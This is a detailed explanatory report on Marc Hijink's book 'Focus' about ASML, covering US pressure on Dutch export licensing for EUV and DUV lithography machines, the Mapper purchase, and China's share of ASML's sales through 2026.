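# Marc Hijink's book "Focus" on US and Chinese pressure on ASML and the Netherlands

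## What is "Focus", and what does a reader need to know first?

*Focus* is a book about ASML, the Dutch company that builds the machines chipmakers use to print circuits onto silicon. Its author, Marc Hijink, is a financial reporter and technology columnist at the Dutch newspaper NRC. ASML began in 1984 as an offshoot of the electronics group Philips and is based in Veldhoven, a small town next to Eindhoven. It doesn't make chips itself but sells its machines to companies that do, including TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea, Intel in the United States and manufacturers in China.

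Diplomats take an interest in ASML because of its Chinese customers. The United States wants to keep China from making the most advanced chips, which are used in weapons and artificial intelligence as well as in phones. The machines for making those chips come from ASML, which needs the Dutch government's permission to ship them. Hijink describes how ASML got so far ahead of its rivals and what happened once the US and Chinese governments noticed.

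The Dutch original, subtitled *De wereld van ASML* ("The world of ASML"), appeared in October 2023. Mark Whittle's English translation, *The ASML Way*, followed in April 2024, according to Bol's listing for *Focus*. The book has forty short chapters in five parts, plus an epilogue, according to the table of contents on Jongbloed's page for the book. Most of the politics is in the six chapters of Part IV, "In the Spotlight" (chapters 28 to 33).

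The publisher, Balans, lists a new paperback of *Focus* dated 16 October 2025, and the online bookseller AbeBooks advertises a "third, updated English edition" of November 2025. Neither specifies what Hijink updated. Most of the reviews and interviews concern the text of 2023 and 2024, so they don't show what he thinks of later events.

### Three years inside

Hijink told Judy Lin of the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES Asia, in *What made ASML so successful today*, that the book began when he asked ASML to let him follow it behind the scenes as it coped with pandemic shortages. After a year he wrote a long article for NRC, and a publisher asked whether it could become a book. He then asked ASML for permission to write one and to check what he heard with outside sources, and the company agreed.

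According to the Dutch IT magazine Computable, which interviewed Hijink, "Focus" is based on some 300 conversations and reporting trips over more than ten years, and he followed ASML from within for over three years. He spoke to the company's pioneers and current leaders, and to politicians in Brussels, Washington and The Hague. According to Computable's review, his inside access began in 2021, and he took leave in 2023 to write.

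Part of the book's funding came from the Fonds Bijzondere Journalistieke Projecten, a Dutch fund for long journalistic projects. A group of journalists set it up in 1990, and the Ministry of Education and Culture supports it, according to NIAS's *Fonds Bijzondere Journalistieke Projecten*. The fund's *Jaarverslag 2023* (2024) lists the book among the projects supported under its investigative scheme. Grants under that scheme averaged €5,600 in 2021 and €10,275 in 2023, so unless Hijink's was far above average, it paid for a small part of the work. ASML paid nothing and did not interfere with the content, according to *About Marc Hijink* on the book's website, Focus – The ASML Way.

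That last assurance comes from the author, and so do most of the others. He said in *It's ASML All the Way Down*, an episode of the podcast Curious Worldview, that ASML had asked him to create a mirror for the company and never tried to steer his conversations. At a launch evening in an Eindhoven bookshop he said, "I spared no one and was able to work in complete freedom". Innovation Origins' *ASML is the premium Europe owes the U.S.* (2023) reported that ASML employees there said the boardroom was "not at all happy with" some paragraphs in the book. But Hijink also told Computable that ASML had helped set up conversations and get him into laboratories.

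These statements are compatible, because a company can arrange interviews without interfering in the writing. Still, whoever arranges the interviews has some influence over whom the reporter meets, and a reporter who spends three years among engineers and executives will probably come to see an export ban partly from the point of view of the people who lose the sale. Hijink told the Eindhoven audience that everyone outside the company had welcomed him too, including at the White House and TSMC, and that he first put this down to himself before he realised how much ASML's name counted.

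In return, Hijink got substantial material that a commissioned company history would be unlikely to dwell on. The book describes how a new warehouse and its software failed so badly in 2021 that staff went back to pen and paper. When Computable asked for his biggest revelation, he named two: that ASML bought the bankrupt Delft firm Mapper in 2019 under pressure from the Pentagon, and that one of the Chinese former employees who had stolen company secrets went on to work for Huawei. He said ASML was not necessarily pleased to see the theft come up.

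It is less clear whether the arrangement would have survived an accusation about ASML's own dealings with governments. In its *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025), ASML called the claims in another Dutch book, evidently the one by the journalists Baazil and Koc, "highly inaccurate", and objected above all to passages about offers to governments and broken agreements. ASML may be right about that book, so its objection doesn't show that Hijink went easy on the company. But it shows that ASML is most protective about its dealings with governments, which is also where Hijink's account most needs outside checking.

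### How reviewers received it

The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant praised the book's humour and pace. Het Financieele Dagblad, a Dutch financial daily, called it excellent and thought it would take readers a long way towards understanding why the Americans had turned on ASML. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, endorsed it warmly. All three verdicts appear in *Reviews*, on the book's website, so they are the ones Hijink chose to display. One anonymous reader's comment there closely matches a Goodreads review whose writer mentions working at ASML. *Focus* also made the 2024 longlist of the Brusseprijs, a Dutch prize for journalistic books, according to Standaard Boekhandel's page for it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, held a public event about the book.

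Menno Tamminga (2023), in *ASML. Het mirakel in Veldhoven dat Brabant ontwricht*, wrote one of the more political reviews, and disclosed that he is a former colleague of Hijink's. In his reading, the Netherlands is a political Tom Thumb between giants, and ASML is a novice that until a few years ago had cultivated no political allies beyond the Ministry of Economic Affairs. He quotes Hijink as writing that nothing guarantees the US will not force through more restrictions, which it did in the month the book came out.

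The criticism of *Focus* comes from ordinary readers. Some 1,250 people have rated it on Goodreads, 87 per cent with four or five stars, but several written reviews call it uncritical, and two describe it as a PR or puff piece. The most specific complaint about the politics dates from February 2026, when a Dutch reader wrote that the book largely leaves out the role of government and European industrial policy, so one learns little about how political choices and security concerns shaped ASML's position. Another reader, in June 2025, found "a lot" on American export rules and took the book to suggest that the military case for them is exaggerated, because military chips are usually made with older, more robust processes.

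*Inside the power struggle over ASML* (2024), an unsigned blog review for Chinese readers, gives a third impression of the book, in which ASML and the Netherlands constantly try to resist the American controls. The blogger expected a Chinese edition to lose as much as a fifth of the text. The review is a weak source, but it is compatible with the Dutch complaint, because a book can contain plenty of politics and still tell the story mainly from Veldhoven.

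### What the machine does

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The chipmaker covers the wafer with a light-sensitive coating and puts it into a lithography machine, which Hijink compared to a "giant copier" when he spoke to Lin. Inside the machine, light picks up the pattern of one circuit layer from a plate called a mask. Lenses or mirrors shrink the image and project it onto a small patch of the wafer, then the wafer shifts and the machine prints the next patch. Other equipment then develops the exposed coating and etches the pattern into the material underneath. The wafer goes through this cycle dozens of times, at least once for each layer.

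How fine a pattern the machine can print depends mainly on two things: the wavelength of the light, λ, and the numerical aperture, NA, which measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus on the wafer. The usual rule of thumb is

smallest half-pitch ≈ k₁ × λ / NA

where the half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a repeating pattern, and k₁ is a factor for the rest of the process. It cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. With k₁ at 0.3, typical machines compare as follows.

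| Type | Wavelength | NA | Half-pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, dry | 193 nm | 0.93 | about 62 nm |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | about 43 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | about 12 nm |

DUV stands for deep ultraviolet, the older technology, which still makes most chips. Immersion DUV uses the same light but puts a film of water between the last lens and the wafer. Water bends light more strongly than air does, which allows the larger aperture. Chipmakers can also print one layer in several passes, each slightly offset, to get finer patterns than those in the table. This takes longer and produces more faulty chips, but it lets immersion DUV print some of the fine patterns for which ASML built EUV. Much of the later argument about China depends on this overlap.

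Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses, because air and glass absorb EUV light. To make the light, a laser hits tiny droplets of molten tin and turns them into a glowing plasma. According to a passage from the book quoted in the unsigned blog review, 1.5 million watts from the grid produce a 30-kilowatt laser beam, which yields 100 watts of EUV light, of which about one watt reaches the wafer. The blogger notes that these figures describe an earlier stage of the technology. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, which Hijink says are so flat that a laser beam reflected off one could hit a golf ball on the moon.

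Nobody else sells such a machine. Hijink told Computable that competitors did not dare to take the technical steps or make the investments, and that even ASML's customers needed more than ten years to get EUV into volume production, which Samsung and TSMC did in 2018. He stressed to Lin that ASML kept up its research spending through downturns and shipped machines that did not yet work properly, then fixed them with the customer. Suppliers build about 80 per cent of a machine, so a rival would also have to reproduce what Zeiss and many other firms make.

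ASML also built on American work. One Goodreads reviewer complains that the book glosses over how much of EUV came out of American national laboratories at the taxpayer's expense, though the reviewer concedes that it covers the transfer in simplified form. Those laboratories did do much of the early work. Another reader's summary of the book attributes ASML's monopoly on the technology to its purchase, with Intel's help, of the American firm Silicon Valley Group. The American contribution to EUV is one reason Washington thinks it has a say in where the machines go.

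The Japanese firms Nikon and Canon also sell DUV machines, but ASML has over 90 per cent of sales of the equipment for less advanced chips, according to the Economist article *ASML's boss has a warning for Europe* (2025). The publicity for *Focus* gives a similar figure for chips rather than machine sales, that about 90 per cent of the world's chips come from factories with ASML machines. The Dutch Foundation for Literature's version, Letterenfonds' *Focus*, wrongly describes 90 per cent of chips as "made by ASML".

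### Who decides on an export

Lithography machines can count as dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of some forty countries that includes the United States and the Netherlands but not China, maintains a common list of such goods, with technical thresholds that determine which versions are covered. The list has no legal force of its own, so each country has to write it into law. EU members do this through a shared regulation. Countries can also add their own controls. EUV is on the Wassenaar list and needs an export licence (Sanne van der Lugt, 2024, *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*).

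ASML applies to the Dutch government for a licence to ship a particular machine to a particular customer. The government considers the product, the buyer and the likely use, and it can grant, refuse or revoke the licence. Other Wassenaar countries can object, but they have no vote. So when an American official says that China should not have a certain machine, that is a request, which becomes binding under Dutch law only if the Dutch government acts on it. In the best-known case, the government approved the export of an EUV machine to China in 2018 but then, under American pressure, did not let it go ahead.

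The US has a second route, through its own law. American rules can apply to foreign products that contain American parts, as ASML's machines do, so a sale that is legal under Dutch law can still violate US rules. According to Tamminga, the US restrictions of October 2023 in effect banned exports of some older ASML models to China because of their American components, while the most modern machines already needed a Dutch licence.

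Hijink told Lin that ASML would like export control to become a European matter, but that the decisions remain national, so a company of world importance depends on a relatively small government. In his book, he said, he argues that ASML has outgrown the Netherlands and should count as a European company. Van der Lugt, a China expert at the Leiden Asia Center who stood for parliament for the pro-European party Volt in 2023, likewise calls the American pressure a European problem. In *ASML deserved better*, Van der Lugt (2025) adds that export policy is a job for governments, and that blaming the company lets politicians avoid responsibility.

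European politicians differed in what they wanted from those governments. Hoogeveen, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, told Fortune (2021) that EUV machines were "geopolitical assets" and supported targeted limits on their sale. But he opposed American efforts to block immersion DUV as well, and worried that President Biden would not stop at EUV.

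## How did Washington press The Hague, and what did the Dutch government do?

In 2018 the Dutch government cleared the export of an EUV machine to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker. The machine never arrived, and most of what the public knows about why comes from Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, published in January 2020, almost four years before *Focus*.

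When Hijink discusses this pressure in interviews and at events, he talks mostly about motives. At the book's launch in Eindhoven, Innovation Origins reported, he called ASML "a kind of utility" whose technology has to be available everywhere, and said the Americans see its product as a weapon. He told The Wire China (2024), an online magazine about China's economy, that ASML sees refusing to supply one country as discrimination and that it goes against the company's culture. The dates and meetings below come from other reporters.

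### SMIC's order

ASML has never named the customer, but the Japanese business paper Nikkei and others identified it as SMIC. Reuters put the price at $150 million, and an earlier article in The Wire China put it at $120 million. A former senior US official quoted in that article said American lobbying began almost as soon as SMIC placed the order. Some in Washington suspected that SMIC was a front for the Chinese military, which the company denied.

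The Trump administration first looked for a way to block the sale directly. US rules could apply to a foreign machine if US-made parts accounted for more than a quarter of its value. The Commerce Department audited the EUV machine and, according to one of Reuters' sources, found that it was below that threshold. The administration then tried to persuade the Dutch government to stop the sale. US and Dutch officials held at least four rounds of talks, and Pentagon officials met their Dutch counterparts several times, including at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019. The US also asked Japan for assurances that it would not sell next-generation lithography machines to China, according to The Wire China. In June 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo visited The Hague and urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale.

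The licence expired unused on 30 June 2019. On 18 July Rutte visited the White House, where deputy national security adviser Charles Kupperman raised the matter with the Dutch delegation. Rutte received an intelligence report on what might happen if China acquired ASML's technology. (Rutte had also visited Trump in July 2018, which may be why ITPro's *Report claims US pressured Dutch government to scrap China trade deal* puts the meeting a year too early.) The Dutch government normally considers a renewal within eight weeks, but its public database showed no new licence in that period. Reuters concluded that the pressure appeared to have worked.

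Baazil and Koc (2025) give a harsher account of the same meeting in *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld*. They covered ASML for Bloomberg and spoke to more than a hundred people on condition of anonymity. In their account, the conversation in the Cabinet Room was jovial until the Americans brought up SMIC's order. The Americans warned that if the Netherlands made the "wrong choice", it would no longer receive US-made parts, such as the laser that only Cymer in San Diego could supply, and EUV production would stop. According to the classified dossier, whose contents Baazil and Koc say they know, Chinese chips were several generations behind, and one type of machine would let China close the gap. Rutte thanked his hosts and promised a careful decision.

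The two accounts agree on the date, the subject and the dossier, but differ on who delivered the message. Baazil and Koc say Trump himself did, while Reuters could not establish whether he mentioned ASML at all. The threat to cut off parts appears only in the book. It matters because it would make the meeting an ultimatum, whereas Reuters describes an appeal to shared security. The specific passages in the book that ASML disputes are about its own conduct, not this meeting.

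The licence had already lapsed when Rutte reached Washington, so the meeting can only have affected the renewal. Van der Lugt writes that the Americans had convinced Rutte before the expiry date, which is possible given Pompeo's visit but doesn't match Reuters' order of events. The Dutch government did not announce a refusal. In early 2021 ASML told The Wire China that The Hague was still processing its request. Leaving the application open had the same effect as a refusal, and it spared the government from having to defend one to Beijing.

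James Andrew Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told The Wire China: "Left to their own devices, the Dutch would have approved the license." The 2018 licence suggests he is right. ASML had little financial reason to fight the delay. Its chief executive, Peter Wennink, said in January 2020 that it would have "zero impact" on the company's finances, according to *ASML looks to future as focus falls on China-US tension* (2020).

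### Mapper

Hijink's own reporting contributes most on ASML's purchase of Mapper in the same months, which he put first among the book's revelations when he spoke to Computable. Mapper went bankrupt at the end of 2018. NRC published a subscriber-only excerpt about the Pentagon's pressure, and the book's Dutch website, Focus – de Wereld van ASML, links to it. *Pentagon pushed for ASML's acquisition of Mapper*, by Paul van Gerven, summarises an NRC reconstruction that is probably the same text or a version of it.

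Mapper, a spin-off from Delft University of Technology, used beams of electrons instead of light to write chip patterns. ASML had looked at the technique and decided around 2000 that it would always be too slow for mass production. Mapper eventually began to market it for making chips that are each unique, which has uses in security and apparently caught the Pentagon's attention.

According to van Gerven's summary, the US military first worked with a contractor to save Mapper. The plan fell through, Mapper collapsed, and its patents were up for sale. Mapper had earlier approached possible investors in China, so the Pentagon urged the Dutch government to step in. Mona Keijzer, the state secretary for economic affairs, went to Veldhoven to talk to ASML about keeping Mapper in Western hands. ASML outbid the other bidders. According to an NRC article about a later espionage case, ASML hired more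 than a hundred of Mapper's engineers in early 2019 and used their electron beams to inspect chips.

The accounts of the Pentagon's role all go back to Hijink or his newspaper, so they don't corroborate one another. ASML's page about Mapper's co-founder, *Marco Wieland*, confirms the purchase but doesn't give a motive. Wennink's comments at the time do fit the accounts of pressure. A week before the purchase, he told van Gerven's magazine, Bits&Chips, that the market for Mapper's machines was tiny and mainly driven by the US military, "one tool a year at most". He didn't mention that Keijzer had visited him a few weeks earlier. ASML did find a use for the engineers, so the purchase wasn't purely a favour, but it is hard to see why ASML would have rushed to buy Mapper if it thought the market was that small.

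The rescue also came late if the aim was to keep the technology away from rivals of the US. Hijink spoke to Computable about the danger of Chinese ownership, and the later NRC article also mentions Russia. But Rusnano, a Russian state investment company, had held a large stake in Mapper since 2012, and in return Mapper had built a factory in Moscow to make the tiny lenses that focus the beams. More than ten of the engineers who moved to ASML were Russian. Prosecutors later accused one of them, German A., of passing trade secrets from ASML and the chipmaker NXP to Russia. Investigators found 105 ASML documents on his devices, though none were blueprints for a machine.

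In the Mapper case, a member of the Dutch government asked a private company to spend its own money on a problem that the Pentagon had noticed too late. The government did not use an export licence. Computable's review of *Focus* mentions that politicians from The Hague regularly visit Veldhoven and get involved in ASML's takeovers. So the Dutch reader's complaint that the book leaves out the role of government is weaker here than on industrial policy.

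### What the government said in public

The Dutch government said very little publicly. When Reuters asked about the SMIC licence, Rutte's spokeswoman replied that the government could not discuss individual cases. The foreign ministry added that it had sovereign discretion over licences for dual-use goods. In 2024 it still declined to discuss its talks with the Americans, telling The Wire China that it judges each application separately and bases its policy on national security.

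The Chinese and American ambassadors were more open, and both spoke to Het Financieele Dagblad within days of each other in mid-January 2020. The Chinese ambassador, Xu Hong, was worried that the Netherlands was letting trade become political. "We wouldn't want the Dutch to cave in under US pressure," he said, and warned that this would harm relations. The American ambassador, Pete Hoekstra, confirmed that his government had made its position very clear to the Dutch and said the technology "doesn't belong in certain places". English accounts of the interviews appear in DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020) and van Gerven's *US confirms pressure on Dutch to block EUV scanner export*.

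Rutte responded at his weekly press conference that "our country makes its own wise decisions". This was legally true, but because the government never explains individual licence decisions, the public could not tell whether this one was independent or a concession to American pressure, which the American ambassador had just confirmed. The secrecy also has ordinary reasons, since licence applications contain companies' commercial secrets and, in this case, the government also held another country's intelligence.

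Hijink gave The Wire China a more commercial explanation of Dutch reluctance. He said the Dutch are entrepreneurs who "just want to make money" and would need something in return for giving up sales to China. In 2024, he doubted that Trump would have much to offer if he returned to office.

### From EUV to immersion DUV

Hoogeveen's worry in 2021 that Biden would not stop at EUV was justified. In January 2023 ASML (2023) told investors that governments still had to work out new export measures and put them into law, and that it expected no material effect on that year's results. In June the Dutch government decided to require a licence for the most capable immersion DUV machines, and the rule took effect in September. According to Louis Gore-Langton's *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026), the rule followed an agreement with Washington and Tokyo.

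American officials argued that Chinese chipmakers could make advanced chips by combining these older machines with what the officials called booster technologies. Van der Lugt objects that those technologies are mostly etching tools from American companies. When the US got the EUV sale stopped in 2019, those companies could still sell their best etching tools to China, and the American controls of October 2022 also left out etching until Dutch companies complained. Van der Lugt also writes that Washington brought its support for Ukraine into the negotiations, but gives no source.

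The American technical argument could be right even if Van der Lugt is correct about the double standard. In 2023 Huawei unveiled a phone with a seven-nanometre chip that many had thought beyond China's abilities. Analysts told The Wire China that SMIC had probably made the chip by exposing the same layer several times on DUV machines. At the end of that year the Dutch government partly revoked a licence for two DUV models. ASML said this affected a small number of customers in China.

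Washington had already acted alone in October 2023, four months after the Dutch decision, by extending its rules to DUV machines that The Hague had deliberately left unrestricted. Van der Lugt regards this as when the US overruled the Netherlands. Van der Lugt's party, Volt, asked the Dutch parliament to push for EU countermeasures, but the motion failed.

Hijink's warning of more US restrictions, which Tamminga quotes, was out of date almost as soon as *Focus* appeared. It was barely a forecast, because Hijink named no machine or date, and anyone who had followed ASML since 2018 had already seen the American demands grow from one EUV machine to a class of older ones. Joris Teer, an analyst on the panel at the Eindhoven launch, said "You could see it coming" about the October rules.

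Washington next wanted limits on servicing, which includes repairs, spare parts and software updates for machines that Chinese factories already had. In April 2024 the Biden administration sent a delegation to the Netherlands that included Alan Estevez, who was in charge of export controls. The administration reportedly wanted the Dutch to order companies to stop servicing sensitive equipment sold before the Dutch controls took effect, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024). Hijink said that this would be "like pulling the plug", because the machines need experts to keep them running, and that the Netherlands had always hesitated because it would breach contracts. That summer ASML was still supporting the advanced DUV machines it had sold to China before the rules changed.

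In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its licence rule for new sales to further DUV models in ASML's Twinscan series, according to ABI Research's *Dutch Defense Minister Accuses China of Using Cyber Espionage*. This brought Dutch law closer to the limits Washington had set eleven months earlier. The extension may have been another concession, an attempt to take the decision back from Washington, or both.

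American pressure over DUV continued in 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House China Chair Warns* (2026) reported that in April John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China Committee, urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to act because ASML planned to start shipping some DUV machines to China as early as that autumn. The same month, members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, a bill to make allies match American controls. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, responded much as Rutte had in 2020, saying that "every country can best decide for itself". He also argued that the Dutch found it odd that Washington wanted to stop sales of older DUV tools when the Trump administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200 AI chips, which require EUV machines to make.

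### An EUV machine in China?

In June 2026 the dispute returned to EUV. Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told senior ASML executives in a series of meetings that an EUV machine might be operating in China. Anonymous officials said they had indications that ASML was not acting in good faith, citing exports of EUV-related equipment. Gore-Langton writes that the officials declined to show any evidence because it was sensitive. The Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had proof.

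ASML said it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any part specially designed for one. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reports that the company told American officials it knew the location of all 340 EUV machines it had made, including 26 no longer in use, and that none were in China. The machines are about the size of a school bus and weigh some 180 tonnes. ASML says that only it can transport them, that it monitors them online and that they need constant servicing.

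The Dutch foreign ministry first responded that the Netherlands enforces its restrictions "very strictly" and always acts when necessary, according to NL Times' *US commerce secretary raises concerns over reports ASML machine reached China* (2026). Sjoerdsma went to Washington in late June to make the same case to Lutnick and members of Congress. On 2 July he told The Economist that the government was not then investigating the claim but would if there were something to investigate. He would not describe his conversations with Lutnick.

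By early July nobody had made any evidence public, and ASML said it had repeatedly asked for it and received none. People briefed on the allegation called it "unverified" but "not unfounded", which is hard to assess without knowing what they saw. Many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole machine had reached China, for roughly the reasons ASML gives. Some thought it more plausible that components had got there through suppliers or other third parties. ASML's statement about its own shipments doesn't exclude that possibility.

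Reuters separately reported in December 2025 that a team of former ASML engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, which had not yet produced working chips. Even if the report is correct, it would not show that ASML had shipped an EUV machine to China or that the Dutch had failed to enforce their ban.

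## How much does ASML depend on China?

China was ASML's largest market in 2025. Customers there accounted for 29.1 per cent of its sales, ahead of Taiwan with 25.5 per cent and South Korea with 25.0, according to the *Strategic report* in ASML's annual report. In 2024 China's share was 36.1 per cent. ASML's sales to China were about €9.5 billion in 2025 and €10.2 billion in 2024, and none of that came from EUV machines.

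These percentages are shares of ASML's total sales, including servicing and upgrades. Its quarterly presentations give China's share of machine sales alone, which is usually higher because much of ASML's service income comes from EUV machines, which China doesn't have. News reports often confuse the two. Caixin's *ASML’s China Sales Slump as Export Curbs Bite* (2026) calls China's 19 per cent in early 2026 a share of total sales, while the Takshashila Institution's *ASML’s Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026) correctly describes it as a share of machine sales.

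| Period | China's share | Share of |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 14% | machine sales |
| 2023 | 29% | machine sales |
| First quarter of 2024 | 49% | machine sales |
| All of 2024 | 36% | all sales |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 42% | machine sales |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 36% | machine sales |
| All of 2025 | 29% | all sales |
| First quarter of 2026 | 19% | machine sales |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 14% | machine sales |
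| Third quarter of 2026 | 23% | machine sales |

The 42 per cent figure comes from the Taipei Times (2025). The latest figure comes from the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Its article *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026) reports a rise of nine percentage points from the previous quarter.

### The record quarter

The most quoted figure, 49 per cent for early 2024, is China's share of ASML's machine sales, not of its total sales. ASML (2024) reported total sales of €5,290 million for that quarter, including €1,324 million from servicing and upgrades. The remaining €3,966 million came from machines, and 49 per cent of that is about €1.94 billion. heise online's *Lithography systems* gives nearly the same amount. Chinese machine purchases therefore made up about 37 per cent of total sales, not counting any servicing for Chinese customers.

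Weak demand from other customers also helped push China's share of ASML's machine sales to a record. ASML's worldwide machine sales had fallen by 30 per cent since the previous quarter. China spent more in the third quarter of 2025, when it bought €2.3 billion of machines, or 42 per cent of a total of about €5.5 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent almost exactly as much as in the quarter of its record share, but this was only 23 per cent of the total.

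The usual explanation for the surge is stockpiling. Sander Tordoir, an economist quoted in the Centre for European Reform's *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, said China was buying "before the drawbridge gets pulled up". The machines cost tens of millions of euros each, so the purchases showed up in Dutch trade statistics.

The timing does not fit neatly, because the first Dutch licence rule for immersion DUV was already in full effect by January 2024. Part of the gap may come from how ASML records sales. It sometimes ships a machine before final testing and counts the sale only once the customer has accepted it, so some machines that left Veldhoven in 2023 may appear in the 2024 figures. Chinese chipmakers were also buying older models that no Dutch rule covered yet, and they had good reason to expect more rules.

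Stockpiling explains 2025 less well. Customers who have bought several years' worth of machines should stop buying for a while, but ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, writes in the annual report that DUV sales to China were stronger than expected that year. In October 2025 ASML (2025) predicted that sales to China would fall significantly in 2026. In July 2026 ASML (2026) expected about 20 per cent of total sales to come from China, the same share as in January, though it now expected higher total sales. ASML has since raised its forecast for the year to between €44 billion and €45 billion, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ (金融界), in *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026). If China's share is still 20 per cent, sales there will be about €9 billion, only about 6 per cent less than in 2025.

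ASML depends less on China than it did in 2024, mainly because customers elsewhere are buying far more for artificial intelligence. Caixin attributes the drop in China's share of sales in early 2026 to US export controls. The controls may have contributed, but a single quarter is weak evidence, since ASML sold only 327 lithography machines in 2025 and a few deliveries can shift the share.

### What China buys

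Chinese chipmakers buy dry and immersion DUV machines and inspection equipment from ASML, and pay the company to maintain them. They use many of the machines to make chips for cars, phones and household appliances. They also use some of the immersion machines to make the more advanced chips that worry the US government.

Estimates of how many machines they own vary widely because they count different things. Huxiu, reposting an article from the Chinese chip-industry site 芯智讯, puts the number of immersion machines at about 343 in early 2026:

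- About 270 are the NXT:1980i, a model that has needed a Dutch licence since September 2024.
- Another 28 are the newer NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i.
- About 45 are the NXT:1970i or older.

This estimate covers every machine China has imported, so some may no longer work. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which draws on Het Financieele Dagblad, says more than 300 DUV machines are thought to be running in Chinese factories. That figure probably refers to immersion machines too.

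People also cite a figure of about 1,400 ASML machines in China. This is compatible with the 343 only if it includes dry DUV machines and measuring equipment. That is plausible, since 208 of the 535 systems ASML sold worldwide in 2025 weren't lithography machines. The 343 figure is the relevant one for the argument about advanced chips.

These machines need servicing because they work to within nanometres and drift out of adjustment. According to Huxiu, Chinese factories can do the daily maintenance themselves but still rely heavily on ASML to calibrate the main modules, find difficult faults, and repair or replace core parts. The light source, the lenses and the stage that carries the wafer need spare parts on a schedule, and the software needs updating as the factory changes its process.

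Hijink compared an end to servicing to "pulling the plug". ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, disagrees. He has argued publicly that other technicians would soon take over the repairs, though he has a commercial interest in saying so. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a machine can keep running but produce more faulty chips. This would do the most harm in advanced production, where repeated exposures of one layer have to line up. The Dutch government already has some control over servicing. Its foreign ministry told the broadcaster NOS (2025) that servicing a machine covered by the 2023 Dutch rule requires a licence.

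### The NXT:1965i

John Moolenaar's letter to Marco Rubio, dated 20 April 2026, was about the NXT:1965i, an immersion machine that ASML had discontinued. Moolenaar said ASML was now reviving it to get around the Dutch rules. He compared the machine to the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia designed to fall just below an American limit.

The loophole he describes depends on overlay, which measures how accurately a machine places one layer of a chip on top of another. The American rule for this class of machine applies only up to a certain overlay error, so a slightly less accurate machine falls outside it. Moolenaar wanted the US to remove that upper limit if the Dutch did nothing. His main request was that The Hague treat Chinese factories' orders for the 1965i at least as strictly as their orders for the 1980i. He named CXMT, a Chinese memory-chip maker that the Pentagon lists as a military company,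 as a likely buyer.

His letter bases the claim that deliveries would begin in late 2026 on a news item about an analyst's forecast, not an announcement by ASML. His evidence about what the machine can do is stronger, because he quotes ASML's own marketing, which describes a version of the 1965 as suitable for volume production "at the sub 20 nm nodes". That makes it hard for ASML to present the machine as harmless old technology. But neither point shows that ASML revived the model to evade the rules. A company that is no longer allowed to sell its best-selling machine freely would look for the nearest one it can sell, whether or not it meant to defeat the purpose of the rule.

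### What a ban would cost

The MATCH Act would end sales of immersion machines to China and servicing of those already there. Published estimates of the cost to ASML range from about $1 billion to $9 billion a year. They differ mostly because they cover different parts of the business.

The lowest figure, $1 billion to $1.5 billion, covers only servicing. The highest, "up to $9 billion", covers everything ASML sells in China and roughly matches the company's forecast for 2026. IO+'s summary of the Financieele Dagblad article gives both figures but doesn't say who calculated them.

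An estimate from Bank of America lies in between. It covers a ban on selling and servicing immersion machines in China that leaves ASML free to sell other equipment there. ASML would lose 14 to 15 per cent of its revenue and 16 to 17 per cent of its operating profit. Based on the 2026 forecast, the lost revenue would be between €6 billion and €7 billion. The larger percentage loss of profit implies that the bank thinks these sales are more profitable than ASML's average. The estimate is public only through Huxiu's repost, which doesn't date the bank's analysis or give its assumptions. The same article later attributes the 14 to 15 per cent to servicing alone, which cannot be right if servicing in China brings in $1.5 billion at most.

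All three figures seem to be calculated as if ASML would find no other buyers. That would have been reasonable in 2025, when demand outside China for ordinary DUV machines was weak, but it is less reasonable now. According to JRJ, Fouquet said in October 2026 that demand extended beyond 2028 and that some customers were already discussing machines for 2029 and 2030. ASML couldn't replace every Chinese order, because customers elsewhere want different models, but the net loss would probably be smaller than estimated.

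### Selling to everyone, guarding the secrets

The record quarter came after the Dutch edition of *Focus*, so Hijink's account is more useful on the company's attitude than on the numbers. ASML's later conduct fits his picture of a company reluctant to refuse any country. ASML says in its annual report that it has been working to deliver the less advanced machines that the new restrictions don't affect.

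ASML has become much more protective of its knowledge. Hijink told Computable that the company hardly protected its intellectual property in its early years. It had inherited few patents from Philips, and began filing them in large numbers only after its Japanese rival Nikon sued. By 2023 ASML had about 16,000 patents. It tightened security after what Hijink calls a "Chinese hack" in 2015, in which former employees passed on information about some of its processes.

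The former employee joined Huawei in 2022. When Hijink discusses this case in the interview, he says the person had been "accused" of theft, but when he lists the book's revelations he speaks of employees who stole secrets. "Accused" is the safer wording, because he doesn't mention a conviction. ASML itself tells investors that employees and outsiders have stolen its intellectual property, though it doesn't mention China in that passage.

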